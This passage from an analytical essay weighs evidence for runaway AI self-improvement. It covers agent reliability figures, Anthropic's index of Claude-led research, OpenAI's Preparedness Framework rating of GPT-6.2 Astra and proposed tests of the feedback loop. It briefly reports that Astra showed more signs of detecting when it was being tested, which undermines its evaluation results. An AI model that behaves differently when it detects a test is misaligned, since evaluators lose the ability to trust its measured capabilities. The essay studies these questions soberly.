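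Naam also cites OpenAI's figures showing that its models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a day's work consisted of 32 such tasks, and each had an independent 14 per cent chance of needing help, an agent would finish the day without help less than 1 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher because agents can correct some of their own mistakes, but fully automated research would take weeks or months of such work.

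He estimates that the models could complete research tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 per cent reliability. *AI 2027* had forecast 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times as long. An extrapolation from Epoch AI's index gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differ, as Naam says, and a researcher may step in to save time even when the agent would eventually succeed. But with a gap this large, success on coding tests is a poor measure of how much research AI can do alone.

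Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of tasks in the same data, but completed none of them autonomously.

The index can rise sharply without research speeding up much. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's finding that it had seen no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly, or speed up a larger share by a smaller factor.

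Attempts to give agents whole projects have gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents unpublished research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit the pattern in the companies' data, where agents do better at carrying out research than at deciding what it shows.

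Trends in overall ability don't show runaway growth either. Epoch AI's index is close to logarithmic, so its roughly linear rise fits exponential growth, whereas a finite-time singularity would make even this line bend upwards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored almost the same on the index. OpenAI calculates its own version, but Mowshowitz thinks it has too few data points to show whether progress is on trend or above it.

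Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. For example, if each gain in AI's ability speeds up research enough to produce another gain one-fifth as large, all the gains together add up to 1.25 times the original. If each further gain is one-tenth as large, the total is 1.11 times the original. Making the first loop 5 times stronger, or the second 10 times stronger, would make each gain as large as the one before, and the total would grow without limit.

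His estimate seems reasonable for the loop in 2026, when people still do an important part of the work, but it is less informative about what happens after they stop. While people are needed for 10 per cent of the work, AI can speed up research at most tenfold, a limit that rises to a hundredfold when they are needed for only 1 per cent. The loop could therefore stay weak until only a few tasks still need people, then strengthen quickly. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

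### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026 OpenAI said that one of its models had crossed a threshold for self-improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models, appeared on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the larger model, Astra, High for AI self-improvement, but not its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released to the public.

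OpenAI defines such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for managing dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. The model must either be a superhuman research scientist or, for several months in a row, produce a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

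OpenAI used five tests to assess the models:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an experiment at OpenAI failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute |
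| MLE-Bench Revised | Build models for data-science competitions, which OpenAI ranks against reference solutions |

Mowshowitz calls the improvement on the NanoGPT test "a huge jump". This test is the closest of the five to the feedback loop, because a model has to make another model's training more efficient. But someone has already chosen the goal, the measure of success and a small model that takes little compute to experiment on. None of the five tests requires a model to decide what to study for the next six months. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff know from using the model, which outsiders cannot examine. He also notes that Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, which makes its results harder to trust.

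The developer's own rating is therefore evidence that AI is a useful research assistant. Giving every researcher a good assistant could produce a large one-time increase in research effort, even if the returns to research are below 1. RUNAWAY requires the extra effort to produce a system that increases research effort again, and then another that does so after a shorter interval.

### What would confirm or refute RUNAWAY?

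Faster progress alone wouldn't confirm RUNAWAY, because AI companies also keep adding staff and chips. Reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold wouldn't confirm it either, because research could become five times faster and then stay at that speed. That would be an enormous change, but the intervals between generations would stop shrinking.

A better test would hold the number of chips fixed, let AI systems do all the research, and measure how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. If three successive doublings took 8, 6 and 4.5 months, each would take 75 per cent as long as the last, which implies a p of about 1.4. If they took 8, 10 and 12.5 months, p would be about 0.7. A longer series would be more convincing, since one brilliant idea could shorten a single doubling. Shrinking doubling times would confirm RUNAWAY over the range of the test, though a ceiling could still lie just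 beyond it.

If the intervals kept growing after full automation, that would be strong evidence against RUNAWAY for software on fixed hardware. It would not rule out a slower loop that included chip factories and power stations. Slow progress while people still do essential work would be much weaker evidence, because the feedback loop would not yet be complete.

Before then, companies could test part of the question by giving one research group twice as many AI agents and another twice as much compute, then comparing how much each discovers. If the first group gained almost nothing, that would support Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ near zero and make a runaway on existing hardware look unlikely.

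OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds on time, the first few intervals could be known before Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030. Companies or governments would decide whether outsiders could examine them. OpenAI has started to publish data on its own progress towards recursive self-improvement and wants the law to require other AI companies to do the same.
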